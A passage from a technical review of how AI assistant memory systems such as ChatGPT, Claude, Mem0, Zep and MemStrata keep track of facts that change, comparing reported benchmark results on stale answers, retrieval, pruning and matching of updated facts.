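| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% (less certain) | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 9.4% figure should be treated with caution because it comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, which describes the test differently from OpenAI. The article says the test asks things like what project the user is working on now. OpenAI says it uses requests for which the right response depends on how much time has passed. For example, a user who was in Singapore has since gone home and wants takeout for tonight. Dreaming should have changed "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

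That ability is useful because the system gets no new message when a trip ends. Replacing 27:12 with 25:50 is a different task, because the date alone can't prompt that change. A system could do well on OpenAI's test and still miss corrections that users make. Even on that test, the 2026 system failed about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how many questions the test had, what conversations they came from, how it graded the responses or how many of the failures were stale answers. It also doesn't name the models that answered. If the 2026 system used a newer model than the 2025 one, some of the improvement may have come from the model rather than its memory.

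Users can correct ChatGPT's memory summary, but the summary doesn't include everything that ChatGPT can draw on. After a correction, the old value may remain in past chats, saved memories, files or connected apps, just as MemGPT's old messages remain in recall storage. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source.

### Memory in Gemini and Claude

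Google's Gemini also combines saved entries with past chats. Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Gemini could use relevant earlier conversations in its answers. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of a saved entry. If the user later mentions buying a car and nobody edits the entry, it will conflict with the chat.

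Anthropic has moved Claude's memory towards notes that the model writes during a chat. In the older system, which some Enterprise customers still have, software updated a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A deadline that changed in the morning could still be wrong in a new chat that afternoon, unless the user told Claude to update its memory. Since August 2026, Claude has saved short topic files during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that if a user mentions a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation will have the new date.

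Writing immediately removes the delay, but Claude, like MemGPT, still has to notice the change. In the older system, deleting a conversation removed its contents from the summary. Notes in the new files remain until the user deletes them separately, so an outdated note can outlast the conversation that would show how old it is.

Anthropic also offers background rewriting to agent developers, and it too calls this dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that notes written one at a time accumulate duplicates and contradictions. A "dream" reads the existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, then produces a new set of notes in which the latest value should replace outdated ones. This can take a few minutes to a few hours.

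Unlike a model working from a compacted summary, the dream has the original transcripts, so it can in principle recover a time of 25:50 that the agent failed to write down. It also leaves the old notes untouched, so the developer can compare the two sets and discard the new one if it has merged a 10 km time into the 5 km record. Instructions to change a particular line usually have no effect, so the developer has to correct single entries directly.

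## Storing every statement and choosing when asked

When a user's best 5K time drops from 27:12 to 25:50, a retrieval store keeps both messages, and when someone asks, the model decides which time is current. Software indexes the history, retrieves the *k* records that best match the question, and gives them to the model. Each record has a *search key*, the text that the software compares with the question.

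Wu and colleagues tested choices at each step on LongMemEval's longer histories. Their main models were GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, so the gains may not be the same size with current models. Later work supports some of the choices and qualifies others.

### Cutting up and indexing the history

Whole sessions in these histories average about 3,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one question. With the same amount of retrieved text, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly from single exchanges (one user message and the reply) than from whole sessions. Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well with either. Replacing the original text with summaries or extracted facts lowered accuracy because details went missing, except on questions that combine several sessions.

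Qin and Lu later found the same advantage for small records with Qwen3-4B. The model answered 52.6% of LongMemEval's 500 questions correctly when it read twelve retrieved messages (about 3,000 tokens). Another system using the same model answered 45.8% correctly with five whole sessions (about 11,000 tokens).

A small record can be hard to understand by itself, though. If the user writes "I finally beat it, 25:50!", only the previous exchange shows what "it" was. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched single exchanges but showed the model two more on each side of each match. Without these extra exchanges, accuracy on 50 LongMemEval questions fell from 93.2% to 84.0%.

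The search key doesn't have to be the same as the text the model reads. Wu and colleagues had a small model extract facts about the user from each record and added them to its key:

| Record | Search key | All evidence in top 10 | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Its own text | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| Exchange | Extracted facts only | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Exchange | Text and facts | 78.4% | 72.0% |
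| Session | Its own text | 78.3% | 67.6% |
| Session | Text and facts | 86.2% | 70.0% |

Wu and colleagues report that adding facts raised recall (how often the search finds all the evidence) by an average of 9.4% and accuracy by an average of 5.4%. These are relative gains, equal to about 6.5 and 3.2 percentage points.

Extended keys, which combine a record's original text with facts extracted from it, should suit changed facts well. An extracted line such as "the user's 5K best is 25:50" makes an offhand remark easier to match to a question, and the model still reads the remark in the user's own words. If the extraction misses the time, the original text remains searchable. But the facts have to share a key with their record. The search found all the evidence in its top five results for 64.4% of questions when they shared a key, and for 47.8% when each fact had its own entry in the index.

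### Dates and notes

Wu and colleagues also had a model infer a date range from the question and searched only within that range. On questions about time, this improved recall of exchanges by an average of 11.3%. Most of that gain came from one of four comparisons, in which recall rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. The improvement also required GPT-4o, as Llama 3.1 8B produced ranges for questions that implied none. For example, when asked whether the user had started tomato or marigold seeds first, Llama limited the search to the ten days before the question.

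A date filter is risky for finding current values. "What's my address?" doesn't specify a date range, and a search of recent months would miss an address the user gave years ago. Li and colleagues tell their model to search without dates first and narrow the range later. Removing the filter lowered their score by 1.9 points on the 50 questions, which is less than the variation between runs.

After the search, software can sort the records by date. Wu and colleagues always did this, so their results don't show how much it helps. They did test asking the model to write down the relevant information from each record before answering. In the evidence-only setting, this raised GPT-4o's score from 87.0% to 92.4% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 74.4% to 84.8%, but it didn't help the 8B model. Current models that reason before answering may take such notes without being told.

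Even with the best settings, 15% to 19% of all answers were wrong although the search had found all the evidence. These answers made up 40% to 50% of the errors, and perfect search would not have prevented them.

### How much text to retrieve

Retrieving more text can make the newest statement harder to use, even when the search has found it. Poikarayil and colleagues, whose four-statement test showed how badly one outdated statement can mislead a model, also let keyword search fill prompts of different sizes from a list of 455 numbered statements. They asked Qwen2.5-7B 100 questions, 74 of them about facts that had changed:

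| Retrieved text | Average number of statements | Correct, changed facts | Correct, unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 12.2% | 88.5% |

Every prompt contained the newest statement, so a failed search can't explain the decline. For changed facts, every prompt also contained the outdated statement, even at 64 tokens. The extra text therefore added clutter rather than the old value, and the model was already choosing wrong most of the time without that text.

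The model answered fourteen questions correctly with 64 tokens but not with 512. In ten of these it switched to another value, usually the one that is true in the real world, and in four it answered "unknown". On a longer list of 2,310 statements, accuracy was 69% with 64 tokens and 58% with 512.

The right amount of text to retrieve depends on the model. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse beyond 3,000 retrieved tokens, while GPT-4o was still improving beyond 20,000. Poikarayil and colleagues tested prompt size only on Qwen2.5-7B, so their result is a reason to measure the effect on one's own model, but only weak evidence for retrieving little text with a strong model.

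The instructions also affect the answers. An earlier prompt encouraged the model to answer "unknown" when unsure. Given the old and new statements and two unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B then answered 9 of the 74 questions correctly, gave stale answers to 27 and answered "unknown" to 38. The final prompt, which didn't offer that option, produced 33 correct answers and 41 stale ones. Encouraging the model to abstain therefore removed 14 stale answers but also 24 correct ones, which may be worthwhile for a medication dose but not for a running time.

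### Putting a chain of revisions in order

In those tests each fact changed at most once. Qin and Lu tested longer series of changes using objects from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. One line gives an object's first location, and later lines report moves, such as "Update: mug has been moved from shelf to sink." Four other objects move equally often, and all the lines go into one store. When asked where the object is now, the system uses embedding search to retrieve the ten lines most similar to the question. Qwen3-4B reads them in order of similarity, without dates.

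Each row of the table covers 140 cases:

| Moves | Retrieved lines | With order tags | Object's own lines, in true order | Value settled at write time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% | 100% |

Accuracy in the second column fell as outdated lines about the object replaced lines about other objects. Failed search doesn't explain the fall, because the search found at least 98.8% of the lines about the object at every length. Lines about other objects don't explain it either. With one move, the store held only ten lines, so the model read two about the right object and eight about others, and it made no mistakes. With eight moves, nine lines were about the right object, which left room for about one other.

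The model can follow eight moves when it is given the object's lines in true order. This version also skips the search and leaves out the other objects, so it changes more than the order. At eight moves that hardly matters, because only about one of the ten retrieved lines would have been about another object.

The order tags number each line by its arrival but leave the lines in order of similarity. They supply everything needed to sort the lines, yet accuracy at eight moves reached only 64.3%, so this model evidently had trouble using the numbers. Asking it in a separate call to reconstruct the current state before answering did less, with 40.0%. Software can sort ten numbered lines without error, so there is little reason to leave the job to a small model. (Order tags do better on FactConsolidation, where most facts change only once or not at all.)

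In the last column, the system updated the object's record whenever a move arrived, so the model had to read only one short line. It scored 100% again when it had to process the moves of all five objects, so its success did not depend on receiving only one object's moves. However, every line named the object in the same way, which made finding the right record trivial.

The gap between 25% and 100% therefore makes retrieval stores look worse than they are. A store that sorts by date, as Wu and colleagues' did in 2024, should come closer to the 94.3% (8 errors in 140). A model could also work out the answer from the unsorted lines. Each move names the old and new place, and no place repeats, so the current location is the only one the object moved to and never left. Qwen3-4B usually missed this with its reasoning mode off, but a model that reasons might not. Dates matter more in conversation,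 because users seldom mention the old value when they give a new one, as in "25:50 now".

When a fact had changed only once, working out its current value when a statement was stored had no advantage over waiting until the question was asked. When the model had to infer the new location from a description of two steps, it was right 96.4% of the time using the original text and 92.9% using the updated record. On LongMemEval's update questions, the model scored 69.2% using retrieved messages. The best version that worked out values at storage time scored 61.5%, because it missed some passing remarks and stored others under the wrong name.

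### Removing the older statement before the model reads

A store can keep every statement and still hide outdated ones from the model. Qin and Lu compare the retrieved messages in pairs when the question arrives. If two messages have different dates and a cosine similarity of at least 0.55, a model judges whether they give different values for the thing in question. If they do, software uses the dates to identify the earlier message and drops it.

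With full S histories, dropping messages this way reduced stale answers from 13 to 6 among the 55 update questions where Qin and Lu could identify them. Correct answers also fell, from 54 to 51 of all 78 update questions, because some of the dropped messages were still needed. In the evidence-only setting, the stale-answer rate fell from 19.6% to 5.4% and accuracy rose slightly.

Pruning does harm when several values are valid at once. For "how many films have I watched?", the method treats each new film as a replacement for the last. Pruning for all 500 questions lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 45.6%. Qin and Lu then had a 35-billion-parameter model read each question and decide whether to prune. Overall accuracy recovered to 51.8%, and the stale-answer rate on questions about replaced facts was 17.7%, compared with 27.4% without pruning. When a 4-billion-parameter model made the decision,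 it pruned far too often, and accuracy was only 47.8%.

Pruning also fails if the model takes a later target of 24:00 for a personal best, because the software then discards the real one.

### Letting the model search the raw log

In the designs described so far, the search runs once and the model works with whatever it returns. A model with tools can instead search a log of the original conversations, look at the results and try again with different words. Kumar (2026) writes in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that this approach matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks. The post is on the blog of Hatchery, a company whose product is built for agents, so the claim needs independent support.

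Li and colleagues provide the closest test. Their system, ReFind, indexes the original exchanges by keyword, without summaries or extracted facts. For up to four rounds, a model chooses keywords and possibly dates, reads the results and saves useful passages. It then answers from those passages, in date order. The search combines each exchange's own rank r₁ with the rank r₂ of its session:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + r₁) + 1 ÷ (60 + r₂)

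A passing remark ranked 20th, in the session ranked first, scores 1/80 + 1/61 = 0.0289. An exchange ranked 5th, in the session ranked 20th, scores 1/65 + 1/80 = 0.0279. A remark about a time of 25:50 in a long conversation about 5K training can therefore rank above a closer match in a lower-ranked session.

With GPT-5-mini, ReFind averaged 93.2% over five runs on the 50 S questions and 89.3% on 15 questions with longer histories. The best specialised memory in the comparison, STITCH, scored 86% and 80%. When the model could search only once, ReFind's scores fell to 84.7% and 68.9%. Repeated search also made keywords competitive, since a model that can see which words failed can try others. Embeddings clearly beat keywords in Wu and colleagues' single searches, but replacing ReFind's keyword search with embeddings slightly lowered its score on the S questions, to 91.3%.

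The evidence is weaker for changed facts. On FactConsolidation, ReFind with GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 62.7% of questions that need one fact, compared with 54% for the best rival, HippoRAG 2. On questions that need a chain of facts, ReFind scored 8.8% and no rival exceeded 7%. Each link in such a chain requires the newest version of another fact, and repeated search evidently didn't solve that problem for this model. The systems may also have been tested on different sets of questions. Li and colleagues took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper, and those are all whole percentages, as 100 questions would produce, while ReFind's scores match 251 and 35 correct out of 400.

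ReFind could also miss a correction, because once a search has returned a session, later searches exclude it. This prevents repetition and lets other sessions surface. But if a user gives a deadline early in a session and corrects it ten exchanges later, the first search may show only the original deadline, and the next will skip the whole session, including the correction.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested *grep*, a standard tool that prints the lines of a file matching a pattern. Five models using grep answered 116 LongMemEval questions and scored between 77.8% and 94.4% on those about updated facts, which fits 14 to 17 correct answers out of 18. That is a good result for such a simple tool, but the models had more than raw logs to work with. The files also contained dated events that software had extracted beforehand, and the model started with 15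 results from an embedding search.

The software around the model mattered as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of all the questions correctly in the researchers' own software and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a second experiment, which also used the full histories, it scored 94.0% in Claude Code. Sen and colleagues don't explain the 17-point difference between the two Claude Code scores, so the smaller gaps they found between grep and embeddings deserve little weight.

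*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) presents GrepMem, a system that summarizes the context when it fills up but saves every message to a log that the model can search with grep. On two tests of exact details in up to 968,000 tokens of records, a Qwen3.5-9B model trained to use GrepMem scored 97.4% and 95.3%, while the same model with summaries alone scored 13.9% and 6.6%. On questions about recorded agent sessions, many of which concerned causes or changes of state, it scored 46.1% with GrepMem and 45.2% with summaries alone. The log let the model recover details that a summary had dropped, but hardly helped it work out what had changed.

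By default, GrepMem's search tool lists matches from oldest to newest, ten at a time. If the user has mentioned a 5K race time on 14 occasions, the first page shows the ten oldest, and a model that stops there will miss the current best. The model can count the matches and skip ahead, but a developer could avoid the problem by listing the newest first.

The research therefore supports a narrower claim than Kumar's. For facts that have changed once or twice, a capable model searching the original conversations can do about as well as a specialised store, and new messages are searchable immediately. No study here shows that this approach still works in ordinary conversation when a fact has been revised many times.

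This approach also moves work to the time when a question is asked. ReFind made about five model calls per question and took around 41 seconds in its later runs, compared with about 15 seconds for a single search. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for embedding models, found that a model using grep ranked the relevant LoCoMo passages better than embedding search did. But the model used an average of 80,000 tokens for a question about one fact and 209,000 for a question that combined several. For comparison, an entire history in LongMemEval-S has about 115,000 tokens.

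## Settling the current value when the change arrives

A store can also work out which value is current before anyone asks. When the user mentions a new 5K best of 25:50, software saves it, finds their earlier best and marks the old time as replaced, so the model that answers later has only one time to read. Mem0, Zep, MemStrata and P-Mem all work roughly like this, but they leave different parts of the process to a language model.

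### Mem0: a model picks the operation

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a store in which a model makes every decision about updates. It reads each new pair of messages together with ten earlier messages and a summary of the conversation, which helps with remarks such as "I finally beat it". It lists the facts worth keeping. For each one, software finds the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chooses one of four operations:

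```
for each new fact f:
    similar = the 10 stored memories closest to f
    choice  = model(f, similar)
    if ADD:     store f
    if UPDATE:  replace the related memory with f, if f is more informative
    if DELETE:  remove the memory that f contradicts
    if NOOP:    do nothing
```

Since 25:50 contradicts 27:12, the matching choice is DELETE. As printed, DELETE removes 27:12 without storing 25:50, which would leave the assistant with no 5K time. UPDATE doesn't fit well either, because it is for facts that add detail, and 25:50 is no more detailed than 27:12. The working software may have stored the new time in a separate step, but the published algorithm doesn't include one.

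Chhikara and colleagues instruct the answering model to prefer the most recent memory when two contradict each other, so they evidently expected some old values to survive. They tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, which has no questions about updates, so their results don't show how often Mem0 chose the right operation. Qin and Lu ran Mem0 with a 4-billion-parameter model on 140 plainly worded changes to an object's location. It registered only 12 of them, and in 11 of those the old location remained elsewhere in the store. Mem0's developers built it for conversation and used a stronger model, so it probably does better in normal use.

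Mem0 has since stopped overwriting stored facts. Its *the token efficient memory algorithm* explains that overwrites sometimes erased key details and deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later. Since April 2026, a single model call extracts facts and the store only adds them. Mem0 reports that its LongMemEval score rose from 67.8 to 94.4 on its hosted platform, but the release also improved the search, so the gain doesn't show how much overwriting had hurt the score. Mem0 therefore now determines the current value when a question is asked. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes APEX-MEM as also using append-only storage and resolving changes when a query arrives.

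### Zep: each fact has a start and an end

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, store facts in a graph. Its nodes are people, places and things, and each edge between two nodes carries a sentence that states a fact about them. Graphiti, the open-source engine inside Zep, builds the graph and applies this rule:

```
for each new edge e:
    for each related edge old:
        if model says e contradicts old, and their periods overlap:
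            old.invalid_at = e.valid_at    # when the old fact stopped being true
            old.expired_at = now           # when Zep found out
```

Every edge has two pairs of dates. One pair gives the period in which the fact held, and the other gives the times at which Zep recorded the fact and marked it as replaced. Databases with both are called *bitemporal*, and Yadav traces the idea to database research from 1985. Suppose the user gives their best as 27:12 on 23 May and says on 10 June that they ran 25:50 a week ago:

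| Fact | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Marked as replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5K best is 27:12 | 23 May | 3 June | 23 May | 10 June |
| 5K best is 25:50 | 3 June | – | 10 June | – |

The user's best on 5 June was 25:50, but an assistant asked that day would have answered 27:12. The assistant can use the first pair of dates to answer the user's question about the past, and a developer can use the second to see why the assistant answered as it did.

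Zep's *Facts* says that a statement in the present tense, such as "Bob works at Acme", counts as true from the date of the message. If a user mentions "my personal best time of 25:50", that time would therefore count as true from the day they wrote it, even if the race was earlier. The page also says that Zep "attempts to invalidate" an old fact. "Attempts" is accurate because a model has to spot the contradiction and could miss it.

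Replaced facts stay in the graph, and search can still return them. Zep gives the answering model up to 20 facts with their date ranges, so the model has to read the dates correctly. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, Zep answered two fewer of LongMemEval's 78 update questions correctly than full-context reading did, and with GPT-4o it answered four more. Those differences could be chance, but Rasmussen and colleagues suspect that weaker models have trouble with the dates. *post-graph-rag* (2026), on another bitemporal graph, attributes its gains on update questions to the reading step, although that experiment used an earlier version that discarded some of the passages it had retrieved.

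### MemStrata: a fixed rule

MemStrata reduces a statement to a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("the user's 5K best", "is", "27:12"). The subject and relation together form the key:

```
(s, r, o) = extract(statement)             # a model does this
old = the current record with key (s, r)
if there is no old record:   store the new one
else if old.object = o:      count the statement as a repeat
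else:                        old.valid_to = now
                             old.superseded_by = new
                             store the new one
```

Yadav's description of this as working without a model call applies only to the decision to replace the old value, because a model still has to produce the triple. Its instructions require it to keep the value out of the subject and to produce the same subject and relation for two statements that differ only in the value. If the model calls the fact "the user's 5K best" one week and "the user's fastest 5 km" the next, the keys don't match and both times remain current.

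When a statement doesn't reduce to one value, a fallback uses a similarity score and a model to determine whether it repeats, extends or contradicts a stored fact. When a question arrives, the search covers only current records. The answering model receives the original sentence because giving it only the triple led to worse answers.

### P-Mem: one current value per key

P-Mem also gives each fact a key, but it lets different names lead to the same one. Its extractor invents a name without the value in it, such as "personal_best_5k_time". Each key has a *head*, the value that currently holds:

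```
near = the stored key most similar to the new key
if cosine(key, near) >= 0.72 and model says they name the same attribute:
    key = near
old = head[key]
if there is no old value:    head[key] = new
else if new = old:           add the message as further support
else:                        new.supersedes = old
                             old.status = "superseded"
                             head[key] = new
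```

After the update, the head is 25:50 and links back to 27:12. In the full design, a model labels how each new statement relates to the head, and some labels cover values that users withdraw or dispute. But in most of Qin and Lu's tests, a later value under an existing key simply replaced the head.

The four systems divide the work like this:

| System | Writes down the fact | Matches it to an old record | Decides that it replaces the old value | Old value |
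|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (2025) | Model | Embedding search, then model | Model | Deleted |
| Zep | Model | Search, then model | Model | Kept, with an end date |
| MemStrata | Model | Exact match of the key | Fixed rule | Kept, with an end date |
| P-Mem | Model | Embedding match, then model | Model, or order of arrival | Kept, linked to its successor |

### Noticing an update mentioned in passing

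All four rely on a model to write the fact down first, and a model can easily miss an offhand remark. Yadav wrote MemStrata's instructions for statements about software, and they require the model to return nothing for a preference, a decision or a sentence with several values. A model following them could reasonably reject "I'm hoping to beat my personal best time of 25:50" because the fact appears inside a hope. Zep's instructions forbid nodes for times and dates, so the 25:50 is stored only if the model includes it in the sentence on the edge between the user and the 5K.

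Qin and Lu measured the effect of such misses on LongMemEval's 78 update questions. P-Mem processed each history session by session, without seeing the question, and Qwen3-4B then answered from the finished records. They could check for stale answers on 54 of the questions:

| What the answering model read | Correct of 78 | Stale of 54 | Facts per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved messages | 54 (69.2%) | 13 (24.1%) | – |
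| Records written by a 4B model | 41 (52.6%) | 18 (33.3%) | 1.17 |
| Records written by a 35B model | 48 (61.5%) | 11 (20.4%) | 1.12 |
| The same, with looser key matching | 45 (57.7%) | 7 (13.0%) | 1.76 |

Using the 4B model's records instead of retrieved messages turned 22 correct answers wrong and 9 wrong answers right, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). Qin and Lu attribute the loss mainly to passing remarks that the model didn't extract. Having the 35B model write the records recovered about half of the loss. But when the answering model read only the twelve records closest to the question, it scored 56.4% whichever model wrote them, so the larger model's advantage is uncertain.

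Graphiti depends just as heavily on its extractor. Qin and Lu gave it the 455 short statements of the smallest FactConsolidation test. With a 4B model as the extractor, it built 110 edges, and its ten best search results contained the current value for 32 of 100 questions. With a 35B model, it built 367 edges, and the results contained the current value for 78 questions.

Whether a missed remark can be recovered depends on what else the system stores. Zhu and Wu (2026), who work for a company with a competing system, point out in *Agent Zero Memory* that Mem0 searches its extracted facts rather than the conversation, so anything the extractor missed is lost. Zep keeps the original messages, which at least lets a developer extract the facts again with a better model.

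### Recognising the same fact under another name

Even if the extractor catches 25:50, the system still has to identify "personal best over 5 km" and "5K PB" as the same fact. FactConsolidation allows an exact count of these failures because its statements follow templates, from which software can work out the true keys.

The extractor created 346 records, which Qin and Lu call cells, for 239 real keys. Their repair, the matching step at the top of P-Mem's pseudocode, reduced the number of cells to 307. Stale answers to the 64 questions that need one fact fell from six (9.4%) to three (4.7%), but those counts are small. The audit of the longest list, which has 18,332 statements, is better evidence. Among the 5,321 keys whose value had changed, the share with an old value still current in another cell fell from 30.3% to 13.0%.

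The model that confirms a match is given only the two names. When Qin and Lu also gave it the values, it accepted 2 of 135 proposed matches, compared with 37 of 133 without them. Their explanation is that unrelated facts often share a value. A simpler explanation is that an update always has a different value from the fact it updates, so a model given 27:12 beside 25:50 may treat them as separate facts.

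Matching was much harder in ordinary conversation, where old and new values rarely formed revision chains. With the 35B extractor, the 78 LongMemEval histories produced 20,141 facts in 18,050 cells. At most 2,091 cells could therefore hold more than one fact, so at least 88% held only one.

Most facts about a person never change, so a low ratio isn't a fault in itself. But 11 of the 54 answers were stale, and Qin and Lu found old values surviving under variant names. Lowering the similarity cut-off from 0.85 to 0.70 joined more cells and reduced stale answers to seven, but it also merged facts that didn't belong together, and three fewer answers were correct. These runs left out the model's confirmation of each match, so they don't show how well the complete repair works in conversation. Confirmation should matter most when matching is loose.

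### How easy MemStrata's tests made the matching

MemStrata's own tests gave it a near-perfect score. Yadav stored two versions of each of 90 facts about software and asked for the current value, once requiring an answer and once allowing the model to decline. The table shows stale answers:

| What changed | Plain search, had to answer | Plain search, could decline | MemStrata, had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
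| Mostly function names | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Settings | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |
| Version numbers | 3 of 20 (15%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 of 20 |
| Programming interfaces | 7 of 20 (35%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 of 20 |
| All | 29 of 90 (32%) | 11 of 90 (12%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |

The often-quoted range of 15% to 40% for retrieval therefore applies only when the model has to answer. When allowed to decline, the model gave fewer stale answers but also refused many questions it could have answered. The fixed rule is responsible for MemStrata's result. When Yadav turned off only that rule, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain search.

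However, plain search had no dates or other record of which statement came first. In Qin and Lu's FactConsolidation test, numbering the retrieved statements and sorting them by arrival reduced stale answers from 37.5% to 6.3%, close to P-Mem's 4.7%. Showing the model the order of the statements might have removed much of MemStrata's lead without any need to replace old statements when new ones arrived.

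The tests also made keys very easy to match. The two versions of a fact are the same sentence with one value changed, as in "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds in config.py" and the same line with 3600. Yadav sensibly chose this form to stop models from spotting the old version by words such as "outdated". But the extractor therefore receives nearly the same words twice and is likely to produce the same subject and relation. One of the worked examples in the extractor's instructions is word for word a sentence from the function-name test, and another is almost identical to this timeout setting. These two examples can't account for the scores, but they show how closely the instructions fit the test.

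The extractor produced matching keys for 97% of the function-name pairs, but for about 44% on another test, in which the changing facts appeared in free prose. On that second test, MemStrata scored 62%, while a search with results re-ranked by a model scored 74%. Yadav reports this in an appendix but leaves it out of the main results, because some of the altered sentences were malformed and others held several values. The malformed sentences are a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but the sentences with several values are a weaker one, because people do write such sentences.

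A rough formula shows how much depends on matching. If the rule prevents every stale answer when the keys match, and plain search takes over when they don't, then

stale-answer rate ≈ (1 − share of changes with matching keys) × stale-answer rate of plain search

If 32% of answers are stale without the rule, as in the table, a 97% match rate would reduce that to 1% and a 44% match rate to 18%. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* reports matches on at most 2 of 32 LongMemEval questions, which would leave 30% of answers stale, hardly better than having no rule. The true figures will depend on the model and the kind of fact, but keys must nearly always match for the stale-answer rate to be near zero.

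### Fixed rules and model judgement

Yadav compared the fixed rule with an earlier version of MemStrata that left every decision to a similarity score and a model. When the earlier version could decline to answer, it gave stale answers to 39 of the 90 questions, more than plain search did. In the function-name test, it reduced 60 stored statements to 32, almost the same number as the fixed rule (31). Since 18 of its 30 answers there were stale, it probably often kept the old statement and threw out the new one as a duplicate.

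This comparison favors the rule, because the sentences suit it and the judge ran on a consumer computer. A stronger model would presumably notice that 1800 and 3600 are different settings. It could also recognise that a slower race doesn't change a personal best. If the user runs 26:40 next month and the extractor files it under "5K best", MemStrata will replace 25:50 with the slower time. A developer could write a special rule for best times, but would then need one for every other kind of fact that doesn't always take its newest value.

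MemStrata's rule also treats the last statement to arrive as the newest fact. If the user recalls that their best time "was 27:12 back in May" and the extractor produces the same key, 27:12 becomes the current value again. Zep can record that 27:12 held only in the past, if its model gets the dates right.

Rules can be more cautious than this. MINDSET, the system by Dutta and colleagues, makes no language-model calls when it stores or retrieves statements. It groups messages into versioned records and considers four actions for each new one: add it as support, replace the current version, start a parallel version for a different context, or open a new record. After ruling out actions that don't fit, it calculates a cost for each of the others:

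E = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_H·H + w_F·F + w_I·I

D measures how poorly the message fits the record, C the unresolved contradictions, H the damage to an established record, F the creation of needless records, and I the inconsistency within a record. The weights w are set by hand. An action that changes the record's structure must lower the cost by more than a fixed margin.

When a single statement conflicts with a stored value but isn't worded as a change, MINDSET keeps the old value and stores the statement as an exception until similar statements accumulate. This would prevent a stray mention of a 24:00 target from replacing a personal best of 25:50, but it would also leave an outdated 27:12 in place after an offhand mention of 25:50. The search can still find the original message, which limits the damage. On LongMemEval's update questions, MINDSET answered four more correctly than embedding search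 did, which is too few to show that its rules help, though Dutta and colleagues had tuned the weights on LoCoMo rather than on updates.

Fixed rules work best when the key is known in advance, as with a software setting or a field in a customer record. They give the same result every time, and a developer can test them like any other code. In conversation, a model has to supply the key, and if the key is wrong, a fixed rule applied afterwards can't correct it.

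Outside tests suggest that adding more model judgement doesn't solve the problem either. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran Graphiti with the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 on 385 deliberately difficult cases. Graphiti passed 13% of the cases in which an update used different wording from the original, 24% of those with time qualifiers, and 1 of the 40 with several facts in one statement. Some failures occurred because the tests look for details of the original wording, while Graphiti returns its own rewritten sentences, so not every failure was a missed update.

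### The cost of deciding early

Settling values at write time uses model calls on facts that users may never ask about. According to Zhu and Wu, Zep processes each message by extracting entities, matching them to existing ones, extracting facts, working out dates and checking for contradictions. In Qin and Lu's FactConsolidation test, the 35B model that made Graphiti's extraction usable also increased its processing time from 15.6 to 133 seconds per 1,000 characters.

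P-Mem makes one extraction call per session, which comes to about 157,000 tokens for a LongMemEval history. Reading twelve of its records takes about 700 tokens per question, compared with 3,000 for twelve retrieved messages. If all tokens cost the same, the writing pays for itself after

157,000 ÷ (3,000 − 700) ≈ 68 questions

Compared with full-context reading, which uses 106,000 tokens per question, it makes up for its initial 157,000 tokens after two questions. (Qin and Lu say one, but a single full-context reading uses fewer than 157,000 tokens.) An assistant in daily use would soon answer more than two questions. On these update questions, though, reading twelve records used fewer tokens but gave worse answers than reading twelve messages, with 56.4% correct compared with 69.2%.

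## Changes that are implied, withdrawn or disputed

Replacing 27:12 with 25:50 is safe because the new statement concerns the same fact, is true and leaves only one valid value. Many changes don't meet those conditions. A user who breaks a leg has changed how they get to work, even if they never mention the commute. A user may also take back a correction, pass on two conflicting reports, or mention another film they have watched, which adds to a list instead of replacing an entry. A system that always treats the latest statement about a fact as its current value can get any of these wrong.

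### Changes that nobody states

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one invalid without denying or correcting it. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the later remark concerns a different fact, as when a user who cycles to work asks months later how to recover from a broken leg. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each pair appears in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens.

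Every scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in all:

| Kind of question | Example | A correct response |
|---|---|---|
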